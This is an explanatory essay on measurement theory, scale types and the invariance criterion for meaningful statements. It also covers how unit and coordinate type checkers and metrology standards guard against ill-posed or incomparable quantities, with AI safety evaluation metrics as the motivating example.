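# Safety measurement tools that refuse ill-posed questions

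## When is a question about a measurement ill-posed?

A question about a measurement is ill-posed when its answer depends on an arbitrary choice that the question doesn't specify. The standard example is asking how many times hotter one place is than another. If a room is at 20 °C and a cellar is at 10 °C, the ratio of their temperatures is 2 in Celsius but 1.36 in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees. The factor of two comes from Celsius putting its zero at the freezing point of water, so it doesn't tell us how much hotter the room is.

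Measurements of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can go wrong in the same way. These measurements come mainly from evaluation and interpretability. Evaluation means running a system on a set of tasks or prompts and scoring the output, such as by the share of exam questions it answers correctly or the share of attempts on which an attacker obtains prohibited material. Interpretability means studying the numbers a neural network computes between input and output to work out how it arrives at its results. Developers and regulators use both kinds of measurement to argue that a system is safe enough to release, or safer than the one before it. If another, equally good convention would have given a different number, it might also have led to a different conclusion about safety. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains of "largely incommensurable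 practices and incomparable results" in AI evaluation, and points out that reliability engineering and quantitative risk analysis need variables with known scale types and invariance conditions.

Software could in principle track these conventions and withhold a number until the user has chosen them, much as some programs reject attempts to add metres to seconds. Such a tool is still a proposal in AI safety work. It would need an exact test for whether a question is ill-posed, which measurement theory has had for decades.

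### Scales and what may be done to them

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members argued for seven years and made little progress. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) thought the dispute was really about what "measurement" means, and proposed classifying scales by the ways their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

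Suppes and Zinnes (1963) made the idea exact in *Basic Measurement Theory*. They define a scale as a collection of objects with observable relations among them, such as one stone outweighing another on a balance; a system of numbers with its own relations, such as "greater than"; and a rule *f* that gives each object a number so that the relations match. Usually more than one rule works. Kilograms and pounds both give the heavier stone the larger number, and both make the weight of two stones together the sum of their separate weights. A function φ that turns one acceptable rule into another is an admissible transformation; for mass, it is multiplication by a positive constant. Whatever stays the same under every admissible transformation of a stated set is an invariant of that set.

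Stevens distinguished four types of scale by their admissible transformations.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | A statement that survives them | A statement that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one substitution | numbers on football shirts | These two players wear different numbers. | This player's number is higher than that one's. |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Diamond (10) is harder than corundum (9). | Diamond exceeds corundum by as much as gypsum (2) exceeds talc (1). |
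| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Celsius temperature | A rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice a rise from 10 to 20. | 20 degrees is twice as hot as 10. |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* > 0 | mass | This stone is twice as heavy as that one. | This stone's mass is greater than 5. |

Each row of the table allows all the transformations in the rows below it. Lower rows therefore allow fewer ways of changing the numbers, so more statements keep their truth value under every allowed change. Counting belongs below the last row, because the only transformation it allows is leaving the number alone. "There are seven people in this room" involves no unit or zero that could have been chosen differently. Suppes and Zinnes call this an absolute scale.

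Which row temperature belongs in depends on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* classes the Kelvin scale as a ratio scale because its zero is not a convention. On that scale the room is at about 293 and the cellar at about 283, so "how many times as hot?" has an answer, about 1.035. A physical discovery ruled out some transformations that had looked harmless. Suppes and Zinnes offer a way to check whether a choice of scale is arbitrary. If the choice of Fahrenheit were not arbitrary, some experiment in meteorology could show that it, rather than centigrade, was the correct scale, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

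### The criterion

Suppes and Zinnes count a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under all admissible transformations of the measurements in it. Write *S*(*f*) for a statement about numbers that the rule *f* assigns, and Φ for the set of admissible transformations. Then

*S* is meaningful ⇔ for every φ in Φ, *S*(*f*) and *S*(φ∘*f*) have the same truth value,

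where φ∘*f* means "assign the number by *f*, then apply φ". When a statement involves several independent scales, each has its own Φ, and the truth value has to survive every combination. A number computed from measurements, as opposed to a statement about them, passes the corresponding test if its value is the same for *f* and for φ∘*f*.

Changing temperature scales replaces each reading *x* with *ax* + *b*. The ratio *x*/*y* becomes (*ax* + *b*)/(*ay* + *b*), which for two different temperatures equals *x*/*y* only when *b* is zero. When converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit, *b* is 32, so the ratio changes. A ratio of differences stays the same because subtraction removes *b* and division removes *a*. Suppes and Zinnes take three days with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 °F and divide the first change by the second. They get 0.95 both in Fahrenheit and after converting the readings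 to centigrade.

It is tempting to turn this into a list of forbidden operations, for instance "never add temperatures". That would be a mistake. "The maximum temperatures of Monday and Tuesday add up to more than Wednesday's" is indeed meaningless on an interval scale. With readings of 1, 2 and 2 degrees it is true, and after moving the zero by one degree the readings are 0, 1 and 1 and it is false. But "January was warmer on average than February" also involves adding temperatures, and it is perfectly meaningful, because the shift enters both averages equally. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that whether an operation is allowed depends on the whole statement in which it occurs. (Stevens went further and drew up lists of permissible statistics for each scale type, which statisticians have disputed ever since.)

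Ordinal scales mislead people more easily than thermometers do. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, imagines a psychologist whose test only ranks people by ability. The psychologist divides each person's score by their age and conjectures that whoever has the higher quotient has the higher IQ. One subject is 7 and scores 3, and another is 12 and scores 7. Their quotients are 0.43 and 0.58, so the older subject's is higher. But only the order of the scores means anything, so the psychologist could equally well have recorded the 3 as a 6. The quotients would then be 0.86 and 0.58, and the younger subject's would be higher, even though the observations were the same.

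R. Duncan Luce and Louis Narens later generalised Stevens's classification by studying the transformation groups. The mathematician Fred Roberts was still using the same criterion, in nearly the same words, in a 2009 talk on disease statistics at DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers University.

### From scales to coordinates

In the formula, φ can act on a list of numbers as well as on a single number. The arbitrary choice is then often a basis, the set of coordinate directions used to write a vector as a list.

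An arrow painted on a floor reaches 3 metres east and 4 metres north. A surveyor who uses east and north as the basis writes it as (3, 4), while a colleague who lays the first axis along the arrow writes (5, 0). Turning the axes through an angle θ replaces the first component *v*₁ by *v*₁ cos θ + *v*₂ sin θ. Here cos θ is 3/5 and sin θ is 4/5, which gives 9/5 + 16/5 = 5. If asked whether the arrow's first component is greater than 4, the surveyor must answer no and the colleague must answer yes. Both answer yes if asked whether the arrow is longer than 4 metres, because length is invariant under rotation of the axes, and √(3² + 4²) and √(5² + 0²) are both 5.

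A quantity is invariant only with respect to a particular set of transformations, though. If the first surveyor measures east in half-metres but north still in metres, the arrow becomes (6, 4), and the usual formula for length gives about 7.2. So if stretching an axis is admissible as well as turning it, the formula no longer yields an invariant. Fewer properties remain invariant, but whether one arrow is a multiple of another, for example, is the same in any basis. A neural network's architecture determines which changes of basis are admissible, and therefore which readings of its internal numbers can be taken at face value.

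In a footnote, Suppes and Zinnes grant that one can well argue that their criterion is necessary but not sufficient. They suggest that a statement in classical mechanics might also have to be invariant under a change to coordinates moving at uniform velocity. A number can pass every check on its units and still depend on the choice of axes.

### False, uncertain, or without an answer

An ill-posed question is easy to mistake for one that has been answered wrongly or imprecisely. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* (Fisher, 2008) quotes Roberts's example of a claim that is simply false: "I weigh more than the elephant in the zoo." The claim is meaningful because it is false in pounds, kilograms and every other unit of weight. An uncertain answer doesn't make a question ill-posed either. If a thermometer accurate to half a degree shows 20.0 in one room and 20.1 in the next, we don't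 know which room is warmer, but one of them may well be, and a better thermometer would settle the question.

A thermometer can't settle whether 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C. Measuring both temperatures to a thousandth of a degree would give a Celsius ratio of 2.000 with a tiny margin of error, but that ratio would be no closer to describing the heat. Suppes makes the point with the sentence "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶", which contains no unit. The sentence is true in kilograms but false in solar masses, since the sun's mass is then 1. A physicist asked whether it is true would reply that it depends on the unit, but would say yes if asked whether the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth.

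A convenient way to tell a false statement from an ill-posed one is to deny it. The denial of a false statement is true, but the denial of an ill-posed one ("the sun's mass is not greater than 10⁶") is also ill-posed. Suppes therefore proposed a logic with three values (true, false and meaningless) and had to decide how to treat compound statements. "The sun's mass is greater than 10⁶ or it is not" holds in every unit, so it passes the bare invariance test even though both halves are ill-posed. Suppes preferred a stricter rule, under which a compound statement is meaningless if any statement in it is meaningless.

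A similar problem arises in reasoning. Ordinary logic lets us go from the harmless premise that every number greater than 2 is greater than 1 to the conclusion that if a certain stone's mass is greater than 2, it is greater than 1. Both halves of that conclusion lack a unit. Suppes's remedy was to require every line of a proof, not only the premises, to pass the test. The same requirement suits a program that reaches its results through a long chain of steps.

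### Three verdicts

A tool built on the criterion would return one of three verdicts on a requested number. The verdict is *invariant* if the number is the same under every admissible transformation in the stated set. It is *relative to a named choice* if the number depends on a choice that the user has specified, and *refused* if the number depends on a choice that nobody has specified. None of these verdicts assesses accuracy, so the ratio of a person's weight to an elephant's is invariant even if someone badly misread the scales.

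Most everyday measurements would receive the middle verdict, so it doesn't mark a measurement as inferior. A weight of 70 kilograms is relative to the kilogram, and the arrow's component of 3 is relative to an axis that points east. The middle verdict also helps answer a real objection to the criterion. Fisher denies that "40 °F is twice as warm as 20 °F" is meaningless, arguing that the distance from 0 °F to 40 °F is twice the distance from 0 °F to 20 °F on any thermometer. In Celsius, the two distances are 22.22 and 11.11 degrees. The arithmetic is right, but Fisher is defending a different sentence from the one that Roberts and others rejected, since the new one contains a reference point and the old one did not. Another of Fisher's examples shows how useful a reference point can be: if 72 °F is comfortable and 82 °F is hot, then 92 °F is "twice as hot" relative to comfortable. Somebody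 who prefers another reference point will get another ratio, but both people will know why they differ. A refusal therefore need not be final, because the user can supply the missing choice and ask again.

The tool cannot determine the admissible transformations from the numbers alone because, as Suppes and Zinnes stress, the scale type also depends on the relations that the numbers are meant to reproduce. Marchant's slides on meaningfulness use an old example from Roberts, the claim that one can of corn is at twice the temperature of another. The claim is meaningless if the temperatures are ratings from 1 for cold to 5 for warm, but meaningful if they are measured from absolute zero. A data column containing a 4 and a 2 looks the same in both cases, so someone who knows how the numbers were produced has to declare their scale type.

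## How do unit and type checkers guarantee invariance?

Once someone declares what each input of a program measures, a computer can check what the program does with those inputs. Computer scientists have proposed tools for this since the 1970s, mostly for physical units. The tools compare labels such as "metres" and "seconds" and ignore the numbers, so many can check a program before it receives any data. They catch errors such as adding a length to a time. If a program passes the check, the whole program also meets the invariance criterion of measurement theory, which means its results can't depend on how large the units are.

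### Units as lists of exponents

Every unit in physics is a product of powers of a few base units, so a checker only needs to store the powers. If the order is length, mass, time, a metre is (1, 0, 0) and a second is (0, 0, 1). A metre per second is (1, 0, −1), and a joule, the unit of energy, is (2, 1, −2), because it equals 1 m²·kg/s². The International System of Units has seven base units, so a full checker stores seven powers for each unit.

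McKeever (2022) gives the rules for combining these lists. When a program multiplies two quantities, the checker adds their lists entry by entry, and when the program divides them, the checker subtracts. It allows addition only if both quantities have the same list, and the sum keeps that list. For logarithms and exponentials it accepts only pure numbers, whose entries are all zero, because of what happens when the unit changes. If a length of 3 metres is written as 300 centimetres, multiplication and division pass the factor of 100 on as a factor. But log 300 is log 3 plus log 100, so the logarithm turns the factor into an added constant, which no choice of unit for the result can absorb.

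Take the energy of a ball of mass *m* that moves at speed *v* at height *h*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity:

½*mv*² + *mgh*

The mass has the list (0, 1, 0) and the squared speed has (2, 0, −2), so the first term has (2, 1, −2). In the second term, (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, −2) + (1, 0, 0) also comes to (2, 1, −2). The lists match, so the checker accepts the sum. If the programmer forgets *h*, the second term has (1, 1, −2), the list for a force, and the checker rejects the expression. It can't catch a mistake in a pure number, though. Leaving out the ½ doesn't change either list, so *mv*² + *mgh* passes.

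### What passing the check proves

A function that squares its input is useful for lengths, masses and anything else, so a practical checker has to let one function serve every unit. The function's type, which is the label a programming language gives to an expression, is then "for every unit *u*, from *u* to *u*²". Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, proved that such a type has consequences for behaviour. Suppose that a program *f* has this type, and change its input from kilograms to pounds, which multiplies the number by about 2.2. The output must then grow by a factor of 2.2², whatever *f* does inside. In general,

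*f*(*kx*) = *k*² · *f*(*x*) for every positive *k*.

The program 3*x*² obeys this equation. An input of 5 kilograms gives 75, and the same input in pounds, 11, gives 363, which is 75 × 4.84. The program *x*² + *x* would violate the equation, but the checker rejects it because its two terms have different units. Computer scientists call such equations "theorems for free" because they follow from a program's type alone.

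The proof compares two runs of the same program, one with the original numbers and one with rescaled numbers. A value with unit *u* in the rescaled run should be *k* times its counterpart in the original run, and a value with unit *u*² should be *k*² times its counterpart. Every basic operation preserves this pattern. The sum of *kx* and *ky* is *k* times the original sum, and their product is *k*² times the original product. The comparison "is *x* less than *y*?" has the same outcome in both runs as long as *k* is positive. A program that passes the check is built from such operations, so the pattern still holds when it finishes. Kennedy proves this for a small language with functions, conditionals and recursion. A result like this, which holds for every program a type system accepts and for a stated set of transformations, is called an abstraction theorem.

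A well-typed program cannot depend on how large a metre is. If the program returns only "true" or "false", this is Suppes and Zinnes's test for a meaningful statement, which requires the truth value to stay the same under every change of unit. They had to apply the test to one sentence at a time, whereas the checker guarantees that a well-typed program passes for every possible input. Botta and Jansson (2026), in *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem*, trace the idea to the covariance principle in physics, according to which no system of units is privileged.

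The theorem implies that if a language offers only ordinary arithmetic and comparisons, no program of type "for every unit *u*, from *u*² to *u*" computes a square root. Programs of that type can only return zero or never finish. A computer usually finds a root by starting from a guess and improving it. The guess must have unit *u*, but arithmetic on an input with unit *u*² produces only even powers of *u*. Zero is the one exception, because zero metres is zero in every unit, but it is useless as a guess.

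Letting the program start from "1 unit" doesn't make its result invariant. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, calculates one step of Newton's method, which replaces a guess *x* for the root of *a* with the average of *x* and *a*/*x*. For an area of 4 m², starting at 1 metre gives 2.5 metres, while starting at 1 centimetre gives 200.005 metres. The exact root is 2 metres whichever unit is used, but the approximation after one step depends on the starting unit.

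The exact square root is invariant, since it obeys the scaling rule √(*k*²*x*) = *k*√*x*, but the checker excludes it because it cannot be built from the permitted parts. A caller can get round this by supplying a guess with the right unit, or the language's designer can add the root as a built-in operation. Kennedy discusses a similar problem with the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. The product's unit depends on how many numbers there are, so the natural program passes the check only for pure numbers. Mikael Rittri's solution is to divide every number by the size of the first, take the geometric mean of these pure numbers, and multiply it by that size. The result is the same, but now the checker can verify that it is invariant.

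Types also restrict what a result can depend on. Suppose a program computes the period of a pendulum from the mass of its bob, its length, the acceleration due to gravity and the angle of release. Only the mass involves kilograms, so no other input can cancel them. The period is a time, so it cannot depend on the mass. It must be √(length/gravity) times some function of the angle. This reasoning is the Pi theorem of dimensional analysis, and Kennedy derives a version of it for programs. If a program receives only the mass, Allen's version shows that the only "period" it can return is zero.

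### What conversion costs

Kennedy's language has no way to convert metres to feet, and the theorem depends on that omission. A converter multiplies by a factor from a table of unit sizes, so its output depends on what the table contains. Allen imagines doubling every stored length in metres, doubling the metre's entry in the table as well, and leaving the foot alone. The converter's input has doubled and so has its factor, so its output is four times as large. But the output is in feet, which nobody rescaled, so Kennedy's theorem would require it to stay the same. (Rescaling the stored numbers and the table together is what makes this a test of the table. If the metre itself shrank by half, the numbers would double, the factor would halve, and every conversion would pass trivially.)

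Programming languages in practical use have mostly left the conversion factor to the programmer. F#, a Microsoft language, includes a unit checker that grew out of Kennedy's research. Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)* shows how to convert grams to kilograms by dividing by `1000.0<g/kg>`. The compiler verifies that grams divided by grams per kilogram are kilograms, but it would also accept `100.0<g/kg>`, because it doesn't check the number against the units.

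Allen's calculus is a small programming language designed for proofs. It includes unit conversion as a basic operation, so that one can prove how much of the invariance guarantee still holds. It separates units from dimensions, so metre, foot and yard are different units of one dimension, length. A program can convert between any two units of the same dimension, but it can add only quantities in the same unit. Adding metres to feet is therefore an error until the programmer writes the conversion into the code.

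A rescaling in this calculus gives every unit a positive factor. Allen calls it coherent if all units of one dimension get the same factor, so doubling the metre means doubling the foot and the yard too. The calculus has two abstraction theorems. A program without conversions is invariant under every rescaling, which is Kennedy's result in the new setting, and a program with conversions is invariant under every coherent rescaling. The coherence condition can't be relaxed, because if a rescaling gives the metre and the foot different factors, converting any nonzero length from one to the other breaks the invariance.

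Neither theorem covers a program that contains a fixed amount of some unit, such as "1 metre". When rescaling the metre doubles the other lengths, the constant remains 1. Numerical programs often contain such a constant, for instance when they stop as soon as an error falls below 0.001 metres. Allen shows that a tolerance proportional to the data avoids the problem. An absolute tolerance also avoids it if the user supplies it as an input, because it then rescales with everything else.

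The conversion table needs its own check. Suppose that it contains three declarations:

- 1 yard = 3 feet
- 1 foot = 0.3048 metres
- 1 yard = 0.9 metres

Going from yards to metres through feet gives 3 × 0.3048 = 0.9144, while the direct route gives 0.9. The two routes differ by a factor of 3 × 0.3048 / 0.9 = 1.016. In a consistent table the factor would be exactly 1, so the checker rejects this one. It would accept 0.9144 in the last line. Whenever the units in a combination of declarations cancel out, the corresponding factors must multiply to 1. Allen's checker takes logarithms, which turns each declaration into a linear equation, and solves the equations exactly. The United States had a small conflict of this type for decades. It adopted a common yard with five other countries in 1959 but kept its earlier foot for surveying until the end of 2022, and the two definitions of the foot differed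 in the seventh decimal place.

A table can also be free of conflicts but incomplete. If it lists the metre and the foot as lengths but doesn't relate them, the question "how many feet is this?" is ill-posed. It has no answer because nobody has chosen the conversion factor. Allen's checker rejects the incomplete table before anyone can ask the question.

### Certify, name the ratio, or decline

Coherent rescalings don't change the factors in the conversion table, so the second theorem doesn't show what would happen if one of those factors were wrong. Allen adds a decision procedure for that case, which traces a program from its inputs to its result and accumulates a ratio of units. Each input starts with the ratio 1. Converting metres to feet contributes m/ft, and multiplying two quantities multiplies their ratios. Both terms of a sum must have the same ratio, since otherwise no single factor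 describes how the total would change. In the examples below, *x* is a length in metres.

| Program | Accumulated ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| convert *x* to feet and back to metres | 1 | certified invariant |
| convert *x* to feet | m/ft | dependence named |
| convert *x* and another length in metres to feet, and add them | m/ft | dependence named |
| convert *x* to feet and add a length *y* already in feet | none | declined |

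A certificate means that no mistake in the table's factors can change the result. When the procedure gives a ratio, the ratio shows how much a mistake would change the result. One of Allen's test programs computes a squared velocity from a distance in feet and a time in seconds, then reports it in metric units. Its ratio is ft²/m², so if the table's value for the foot were 1% too large, the result would be 2.01% too large.

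The last row of the table shows why the procedure sometimes has to reject a program. Suppose, for simplicity, that the foot and the metre are the same size and both lengths are 1, so the sum is 2. Doubling the metre, in both the stored number and the table, raises the first term to 4 and leaves the second at 1. The sum becomes 5, although its unit, the foot, has not changed. This factor of 2.5 can't be predicted from the ratios of units alone, because it depends on the two lengths. The procedure also rejects some harmless programs. If *x* in feet is multiplied by zero before *y* is added, the result is *y*, but the ratios still differ.

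These outcomes resemble the three verdicts of a measurement tool (invariant, relative to a named choice, refused), but a program that the procedure declines has already passed the unit checker and still runs and prints its number. The user is not told how that number depends on the table.

The proof assistant Lean has checked every theorem, so the guarantees are reliable within their scope. That scope is narrow. The calculus has no recursion, so it can't express a program that repeats a step until the answer settles. The three-way procedure covers only first-order programs, whose inputs and results are numbers, vectors or matrices, not functions. The theorems about values apply to exact real numbers, not to the rounded numbers computers use. The calculus also handles only units that differ by a factor. Allen leaves decibels and temperature scales with different zeros to later work, so the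 calculus doesn't cover the question of whether a room is twice as hot as a cellar.

The guarantee covers vectors, including those whose components have different units, such as a position in metres and a momentum in kilogram-metres per second. Allen tests the rules on a Jacobi step, a standard routine that rotates a symmetric matrix towards diagonal form and subtracts one diagonal entry from another in the process. The checker accepts the routine if all components are in metres, but rejects it for position and momentum because the diagonal entries then have different units. Rotating a position partly into a momentum makes no sense until someone decides how many metres are equivalent to one unit of momentum.

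### From units to coordinate systems

A pair of numbers such as (1, 1) can stand for a point or a displacement, but only a point's coordinates change when the origin moves. If the move adds (10, 20) to every point's coordinates, the point (1, 1) becomes (11, 21), while the displacement "one east, one north" is still (1, 1). A type that records only "two numbers" doesn't distinguish them, and neither does a unit, since both may be in metres.

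*Abstraction and Invariance for Algebraically Indexed Types* (Atkey, Johann and Kennedy, 2013) makes the transformation part of the type. A pair **v** has the type vec⟨*B*, *t*⟩ if it becomes *B***v** + *t* when the coordinates change. *B* is a change of basis, which may rotate, reflect or stretch the axes, and *t* is a shift of the origin. A displacement doesn't depend on the origin, so its *t* is 0. An ordinary number has the type real⟨*s*⟩ if the change of coordinates multiplies it by *s*. Kennedy's units are the special case where every transformation is a multiplication.

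Each basic operation has a type that records how its result changes when the origin moves by *t*. Subtracting one point from another gives *t* − *t* = 0, so the result is a displacement, which the move does not affect. Adding two points gives *t* + *t*, so the sum moves by 2*t*. A weighted average whose weights add up to 1 moves by *t*, so it is a point. The same arithmetic applies in one dimension, where the origin is the zero of a thermometer, and explains why an average of Celsius readings converts correctly to another scale but their sum does not. The framework can therefore handle the shifts of zero that Allen's calculus excludes.

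The area of a triangle shows how the types combine. For corners **p**₁, **p**₂ and **p**₃ the formula is

area = ½ |(**p**₂ − **p**₁) × (**p**₃ − **p**₁)|,

where the cross product of (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* − *bc*. Let the corners be (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3).

1. Subtraction gives the two sides (4, 0) and (0, 3). Both are displacements, so the shift *t* has disappeared from the type.
2. The cross product of the sides is 4 × 3 − 0 × 0 = 12. Its type is real⟨det *B*⟩. The determinant, det *B*, is the factor by which *B* multiplies areas, with a minus sign if *B* includes a reflection.
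3. The absolute value removes the sign and leaves the type real⟨|det *B*|⟩.
4. Halving gives the area, 6, and doesn't affect the type.

From the final type, we can predict how any change of coordinates will affect the area. Moving all the corners by (10, 20) leaves the area at 6. Reflecting the triangle from east to west changes the cross product to −12, but the area is still 6. A rotation has |det *B*| = 1, so the area stays the same. Doubling both coordinates makes det *B* equal to 4 and the area 24. If a surveyor measures east in half-metres and north in metres, det *B* is 2 and the area becomes 12.

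Other operations are invariant under fewer changes. The dot product, which is used to compute lengths and angles, is invariant under rotations and reflections but not under stretching, and Atkey and colleagues give it a type that allows only the first two. They prove one abstraction theorem for the whole framework, which states that if every basic operation behaves as its type specifies, so does every program built from those operations. Someone still has to show that each basic operation behaves this way.

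As with square roots, the rules can be too strict. The midpoint of two points moves correctly with the origin, but the type rules reject a program that adds the points and then halves the sum, because no program has the type "from vec⟨*t* + *t*⟩ to vec⟨*t*⟩". They accept the weighted average, which the language provides as a basic operation and which gives the same midpoint. Atkey and colleagues formalised most of this in Coq, another proof assistant, but they didn't build a practical language or a type checker.

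### Gator, a checker for graphics code

Graphics programmers routinely face the coordinate problem. They describe each object's shape in its own coordinates ("model space"), place the objects together in shared coordinates ("world space"), and then work out what a camera would see ("view space"). GLSL, a standard language for programming graphics processors, gives positions in all three spaces the same type, a list of three numbers.

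*Geometry Types for Graphics Programming* (Geisler, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical mistake. To calculate how light falls on a model of a rabbit, a program subtracts the position of a point on the rabbit's surface from the position of the lamp. The lamp's position is in world space and the surface point's is in model space, so the difference is meaningless. The program still runs and draws a plausible rabbit, but when the rabbit turns, the bright patch stays in the same place on its fur, as if the lamp were following it. A mistake of this kind in LÖVR, a virtual reality framework, went unnoticed until a change in the rendering method made its effects more visible.

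Their language, Gator, adds a reference frame, a coordinate scheme and an object to each vector's type. The reference frame is the space the vector belongs to, such as model or world. The coordinate scheme is how the numbers encode the vector, such as Cartesian coordinates. The object is what the vector represents, such as a point or a direction. The lamp's position has the type `cart3<world>.point`, so the compiler now reports an error if a program subtracts a `cart3<model>.point` from it. The object matters because a translation should move a point but leave a direction unchanged. Graphics code achieves this by appending a fourth number, 1 for points and 0 for directions, and programmers easily confuse the two.

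The programmer fixes the error by writing `fragPos in world`, where `fragPos` is the surface point. The compiler then searches the program's declared transformations for a chain from model space to world space and inserts the necessary multiplications. To bypass the rules, the programmer can write `as!`, which relabels a vector without any check.

Gator offers a weaker guarantee than an abstraction theorem. Geisler and colleagues prove that their translation turns a well-typed program into a well-typed program in a simpler language, which doesn't establish that the program's results are invariant. A frame in Gator is only a name and a number of dimensions. If a matrix labelled "model to world" contains the wrong entries, the compiler can't detect the error. It also doesn't check that two chains of transformations between the same frames agree, as Allen's checker does for yards and metres.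 Conversion factors between units are fixed, so a compiler can compare them in advance, but the matrices in a graphics program typically change while it runs.

Geisler and colleagues evaluated Gator by writing eight renderers, for effects such as shadows, fog and mirrors, in both Gator and GLSL. All eight used automatic transformations, up to 11 times in one program. Six needed no unsafe casts, and the other two needed nine between them, mainly because of shortcomings in the compiler. Average frame rates in the two languages were within one standard deviation of each other for every renderer. The only statistically significant difference was in the texture renderer, which ran at 95.8 frames per second in Gator and 93.8 in GLSL. This is good evidence that the checks barely affect rendering speed. The evidence that they prevent mistakes is weaker, because it consists of worked examples by the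 language's designers, with no count of bugs and no trial with other programmers.

Dahlström (2026), in *Type-safe(r) model of geometry in 3D graphics*, reviewed several popular programming interfaces for 3D graphics and found none designed to prevent such errors, either before or while a program runs. The thesis presents Retrofire, a rendering library that uses the ordinary type system of the Rust language to attach similar labels to vectors.

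### Before the program runs, or while it runs

Gator and F# check a program during compilation and then discard the labels. According to the *Units of Measure* chapter of the F# language specification, units play no role at run time. Pint and Astropy, two Python libraries, instead store a unit with every number and compare units each time the program performs an operation.

Checking before a program runs covers every path through it, including an error handler that might run once a year. A run-time library reports a mistake only when the program reaches it, which may be hours into a long computation or never during testing. But it can handle units that nobody knew when writing the program. If a data file labels its second column as feet, the library can read the label and convert the column. In F#, the programmer has to declare the unit of incoming data beforehand, and the compiler does not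 verify the declaration. Many errors happen where data enters a program from outside. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after one piece of software reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds to another that was written for newton-seconds.

Run-time checks take time at every operation, and McKeever reports on interviews in which scientific programmers also complained of awkward syntax, poor fit with other software and expensive rewrites. F#'s unit checks add nothing to the program's running time, and the programmer doesn't have to label every variable. In slides from 2008, Microsoft recommended attaching units to the literal numbers in a program and letting the compiler infer the rest. However, the code must be written in F# or another language with the same feature.

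Allen compares the two approaches within a single language by defining two ways to run a program. One attaches a unit to every number and checks it, while the other uses bare numbers. Allen proves that both return the same number for every closed, well-typed program with a single numerical result, so a program that passes the type check before it runs doesn't need unit labels at run time. The exception is a function that converts between units chosen by its caller, which still needs those units at run time.

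The comparison also shows that run-time checking can miss errors. To save space, Allen's matrices store one list of units for their inputs and one for their outputs, and store the entries as plain numbers. If a program adds a row with the wrong units, the run-time version discards the row's labels and computes later products incorrectly without raising an error. Only the check in advance catches the mistake. A library could label every entry separately, but it would lose the compact arrays that fast matrix routines depend on.

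Some mistakes get past both kinds of checker. Torque, the turning force on a bolt, and the work that a force does over a distance are both measured in newton-metres. Both have the list (2, 1, −2), so a checker that checks only units will allow one to be added to the other.

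## How do metrology standards block illegitimate comparisons?

Torque and energy can both be expressed in newton-metres, so a program can distinguish them only if it also records what each number measures. In metrology, the science of measurement, this label is called the quantity's kind. Length, energy and torque are kinds, while metres, joules and newton-metres are units.

Other pairs cause the same trouble. The hertz and the becquerel both mean "one per second", but physicists use the hertz for regular cycles, such as the vibration of a string, and the becquerel for decays in a radioactive sample. An activity of 96 becquerels therefore can't be restated as 96 hertz. Reflectance is the share of light that a surface reflects, and transmittance is the share that it lets through. Both are pure numbers, so a unit checker stores the same list of seven zeros for each.

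Most AI scores are also pure numbers. Accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is the share of questions answered correctly, and an attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. A unit checker would let a user subtract one from the other, so it offers little protection for the numbers that AI evaluators use most.

A rule against adding different kinds of quantity would be too strict. If a pane of glass reflects 8% of the light and transmits 90%, the sum, 98%, is the share it doesn't absorb. But adding one pane's reflectance to another's transmittance gives a number that describes neither pane. Whoever writes the rules has to decide which operations make sense for which kinds of quantity, and sometimes for which objects.

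### What the international vocabulary treats as comparable

Metrologists define their terms in the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) writes it on behalf of eight international organisations. Two of these organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also publish it as a guide. At the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), ISO reported that 454 standards refer to it.

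The older edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007), defines a kind as what mutually comparable quantities have in common. The diameter of a wheel and the wavelength of light are comparable because both are lengths. Torque and energy are different kinds, so they are not comparable. The vocabulary notes that the division into kinds is to some extent arbitrary. A tool can't derive the kinds from the units, so its designers have to choose them and write them down.

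The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) has separate entries for ratio, interval and ordinal quantities, which match the scale types of measurement theory. The previous edition defined a quantity as a property that has a magnitude, but "magnitude" is hard to translate and some people use it as a synonym for "quantity". The draft drops the word and defines quantities by the comparisons that make sense between them. The drafters reconsidered whether ordinal properties are quantities, but kept classifying them as quantities, mainly to avoid a large change.

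The draft groups counts and ratios as quantities with the unit one. Seven people, a reflectance of 0.95 and a benchmark accuracy of 0.8 all have this unit, so only their kinds of quantity show that subtracting the reflectance from the accuracy makes no sense.

Under the VIM's definition of metrological comparability, two results of the same kind are comparable only if they are traceable to the same reference, which means that a documented chain of calibrations connects each result to it. A carpenter's tape and a surveyor's laser both trace back to the metre, so their readings are comparable even if one is the length of a shelf and the other the width of a valley. A separate term, metrological compatibility, describes whether two results for the same quantity agree within their uncertainties.

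In the 2007 edition, the reference can be a measurement procedure instead of a unit, as it is for Rockwell hardness. An engineer finds the Rockwell hardness of a piece of steel by pressing a standard point into it under standard loads and measuring how deep the point goes. No unit of hardness exists apart from this test. Two Rockwell numbers are comparable if the engineers used the same point and the same loads.

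The new chapter of the draft covers nominal properties, such as blood groups, which have no order. The drafters took most of its terms from a vocabulary for clinical laboratories. In these terms, determining someone's blood group is an "examination", not a measurement, but the chapter includes counterparts to many measurement concepts, including procedures, uncertainty, calibration, traceability and comparability.

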